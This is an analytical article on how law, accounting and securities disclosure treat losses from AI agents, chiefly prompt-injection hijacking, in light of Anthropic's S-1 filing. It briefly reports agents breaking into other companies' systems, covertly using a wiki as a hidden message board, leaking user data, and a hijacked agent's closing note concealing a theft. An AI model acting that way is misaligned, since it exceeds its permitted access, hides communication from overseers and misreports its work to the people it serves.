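Anthropic says it is unclear whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. In most US states, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it took reasonable care, but someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. Carelessness could be hard to prove in a prompt injection case, because a developer can test its agent thoroughly and still miss an attack that works.

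The distinction matters less for stolen money, because US product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The company that paid the false invoice would therefore probably still have to argue about the limit in its contract. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. They cover a consumer's destroyed data but would not cover the company's $88,000 loss.

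Anthropic also says it isn't clear whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which US law protects from most claims over what their users post. A developer would find it hard to use that defence for a payment its agent made, because the agent's model produced the instruction to pay, even if a stranger's web page prompted it.

### When an agent's action binds its user

The filing leaves open whether and when an agent can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. Suppose the owner of the building firm asks her agent to order 100 planks and it orders 1,000. If the order binds her, she owes the timber merchant for all of them and may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. If it doesn't, the merchant has cut 900 planks that nobody will pay for, and may have a claim of its own.

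US state laws have long allowed software to make a contract without a person reviewing it, which makes automatic ordering possible. Legislators wrote those laws for programs that followed fixed rules, so they settle whether an agent can place an order but not who pays for an order nobody wanted. The arguments about authority in disputes over shopping agents apply here too.

A small Canadian case gives some idea of how a court might approach this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong advice about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger hadn't sued the chatbot's developer, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a deployer such as Air Canada can recover the compensation from the developer, which is the question that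 matters most to Anthropic's shareholders.

### Andrew Ferguson on developers and users

At a Reuters conference in Austin in late September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" by themselves, according to Free Press Journal. He suggested holding whoever instructed the agent responsible, whether developer or user. But he expected new questions when a tool behaves unexpectedly, and asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result they couldn't foresee.

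Several incidents had made the subject urgent. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and entered a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. Reuters also mentioned several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models.

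Ferguson's approach works fairly well for these cases, because the developer was running the agents and no outsider had tampered with them. It is harder to apply to a hijacked agent, because the harmful instruction came from an attacker, who is usually anonymous and may be abroad. The user asked for running shoes, and the developer trained the model to ignore text like the attacker's. A rule that blames whoever instructed the agent would point to someone nobody can find, and a court would still have to divide the loss among the other parties.

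His remarks aren't binding. The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but courts decide most claims between a company and the supplier of its agent. Investors can take the remarks as a sign that the regulator won't accept an agent's independence as an excuse.

### Figures for revenue, words for agents

The filing gives many exact figures on other subjects. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report on the amended version, which gives revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The loss came mostly from a change in the value of convertible notes and derivatives rather than from spending.

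The warnings about agents that Reuters, the Associated Press and Fortune quoted don't include a number of incidents, a range of losses or a sum set aside for claims. The 335-page filing may still contain such figures, since reporters choose the most striking lines. But a figure for losses caused by agents would have been news, and the coverage doesn't mention one.

Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports the company's statement that its present policies may not provide "sufficient coverage". Nolan quotes a further warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe. This is little evidence about ordinary claims, because an insurer that could not cover a $100 billion disaster could still easily pay for a thousand false invoices, if its policy covered them.

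Anthropic has been able to price at least one legal risk, settling claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Sellers notes that its insurance didn't cover the whole amount. The two sides could list about 500,000 books and agree on roughly $3,000 for each. Nobody has a similar list of people whose agents were hijacked, and their losses could range from $3 to the loss of a company's main database.

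Comparing Anthropic with other developers doesn't produce a figure either. Ortutay reports that SpaceX, an AI rival, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, to risk factors, compared with 28% for Anthropic. Page counts don't show which company explains its agents better. OpenAI was more specific about agents in its admissions after the Hugging Face break-in, naming the systems and giving the number of users whose images leaked. But the admissions covered a few episodes and didn't include what the harm cost or how many tasks its agents had completed without trouble.

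### When a company records an uncertain loss

Accounting rules also help explain why investors see so few figures. Under US rules, how a company reports a possible loss, such as one from a lawsuit, depends on how likely the loss is and whether the company can estimate it.

| Likelihood of the loss | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Probable, and the company can estimate it | Deducts the loss from profit now |
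| Probable, but the company can't estimate it | Describes it in the notes to the accounts |
| Reasonably possible | Describes it in the notes, with a range or a statement that it can't give one |
| Remote | Usually nothing |

If a loss is probable and could be between $20,000 and $88,000, with no amount more likely than another, the company records $20,000. The accounts therefore tend to show the low end of an uncertain loss.

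These rules apply only to events that have already happened, so Anthropic can't record a loss for agents that attackers may hijack next year. A company also doesn't have to disclose a claim that nobody has made unless it thinks somebody probably will. If a hijacked agent's closing note hides a theft, the customer has no reason to complain, so the theft doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

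All of this applies only to amounts large enough to matter to investors. About $33 million is 0.1% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue. The company would have to bear the full cost of nearly 380 invoices of $88,000 to lose that much, though one such invoice could ruin the small firm that paid it.

Anthropic would probably never bear most of the cost, because it would fall first on customers, shops, banks and insurers. Anthropic's shareholders would lose money only if those parties recovered some of it from the company, or if customers left. Losing customers may be the larger risk. Ortutay notes that Anthropic depends on a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue. The company also warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could cause a public backlash and new regulation, which would hurt Anthropic even if its own agents had not caused the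 incident.

A washing machine manufacturer knows from years of repair records for similar machines what share will break under warranty. It deducts the expected cost when it sells the machines, before any particular customer complains. Developers of agents have only a short history of claims, and their products change every few months.

### Do long risk sections inform investors?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he adds that some parts deserve attention. A company has good reason to write this way. If it lists a risk that later causes a loss, shareholders will find it harder to argue that nobody warned them. Leaving a risk out could lead to a lawsuit, so companies add pages that cost almost nothing to include. Readers have to find the few new facts among tens of thousands of words.

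A warning that a harm "could" occur can mislead investors, because it is literally true whether or not the harm has already happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data, because they alleged that the company already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The threat of such a suit gives companies some reason to disclose known incidents, but investors still shouldn't assume that a harm described this way hasn't happened yet.

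Length doesn't prove that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, either. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays it quite a lot to make the company sound as normal as possible. Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist at Zacks quoted by Ortutay, sees the disclosure as a strength of US markets because buyers learn what they are buying. He has a point, since an outsider would have had trouble finding Anthropic's doubts about its liability limits in one place before the filing.

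Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the risk factors describe harm only where it might hurt Anthropic. By his count, they make up about 30% of the filing's words. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the harm to everyone else, explaining who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

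Chakravorti bases the idea on a register he created of 103 AI risks. His examples from it, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, have little to do with agents. But his question about checking applies directly to agents, because a customer who approves a hundred requests a day probably doesn't have time to notice a bad payment, even with the authority to stop it.

A company could reasonably reply that an invented estimate would be worse than none. The $2.3 billion figure for worldwide losses from prompt injection spread without any traceable source, and a number in a prospectus would carry far more authority. Publishing an estimate would also create a legal risk, because US law protects many forecasts from lawsuits if the company adds suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial share sale.

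The reply justifies leaving out a forecast of total losses, but not incidents a company has already counted. If a developer has confirmed 200 hijackings, it can publish that number without guessing about the future. Anthropic already publishes detailed results on how often attacks succeed in its tests, so it evidently thinks outsiders can understand figures that need careful explanation.

### Figures that would help an investor

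The most useful addition would be the number of confirmed incidents per million agent tasks, along with the total number of tasks. If a developer's agents completed a billion tasks a year and it confirmed two hijackings per million, there would be 2,000 hijackings a year. At an average cost of $5,000 each, the total loss would be $10 million, and if the developer paid a fifth of it, shareholders would lose $2 million. An investor who disagreed with one of these assumptions could replace it and recalculate.

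The developer's share in that example is a guess. A company could replace it with facts by publishing how many claims it received over its agents, how much it paid, and how much of its revenue comes from contracts with no limit on liability. It may not want to reveal how much insurance it has, because people who sue might then ask for that amount, but it could state whether its policies cover hijacked agents.

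An average would still hide the risk of many agents failing at once for the same reason. Two thousand unrelated hijackings spread over a year produce the same annual rate as 2,000 in one afternoon. Investors could tell the two apart if the company also reported the largest number of incidents from a single cause. They would have some idea of how much worse a future failure could be if it reported the share of tasks in which an agent can make payments or delete data without approval.

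Companies would have to use the same definitions for their figures to be comparable. One might count every injection that changed an agent's behaviour, and another only those that cost a customer money. A developer that searches its logs carefully would also report more incidents than one that waits for complaints, and could look more dangerous as a result. Companies should therefore publish a description of how they look for hijackings alongside the figures, and preferably have an outside auditor check a sample of the logs.
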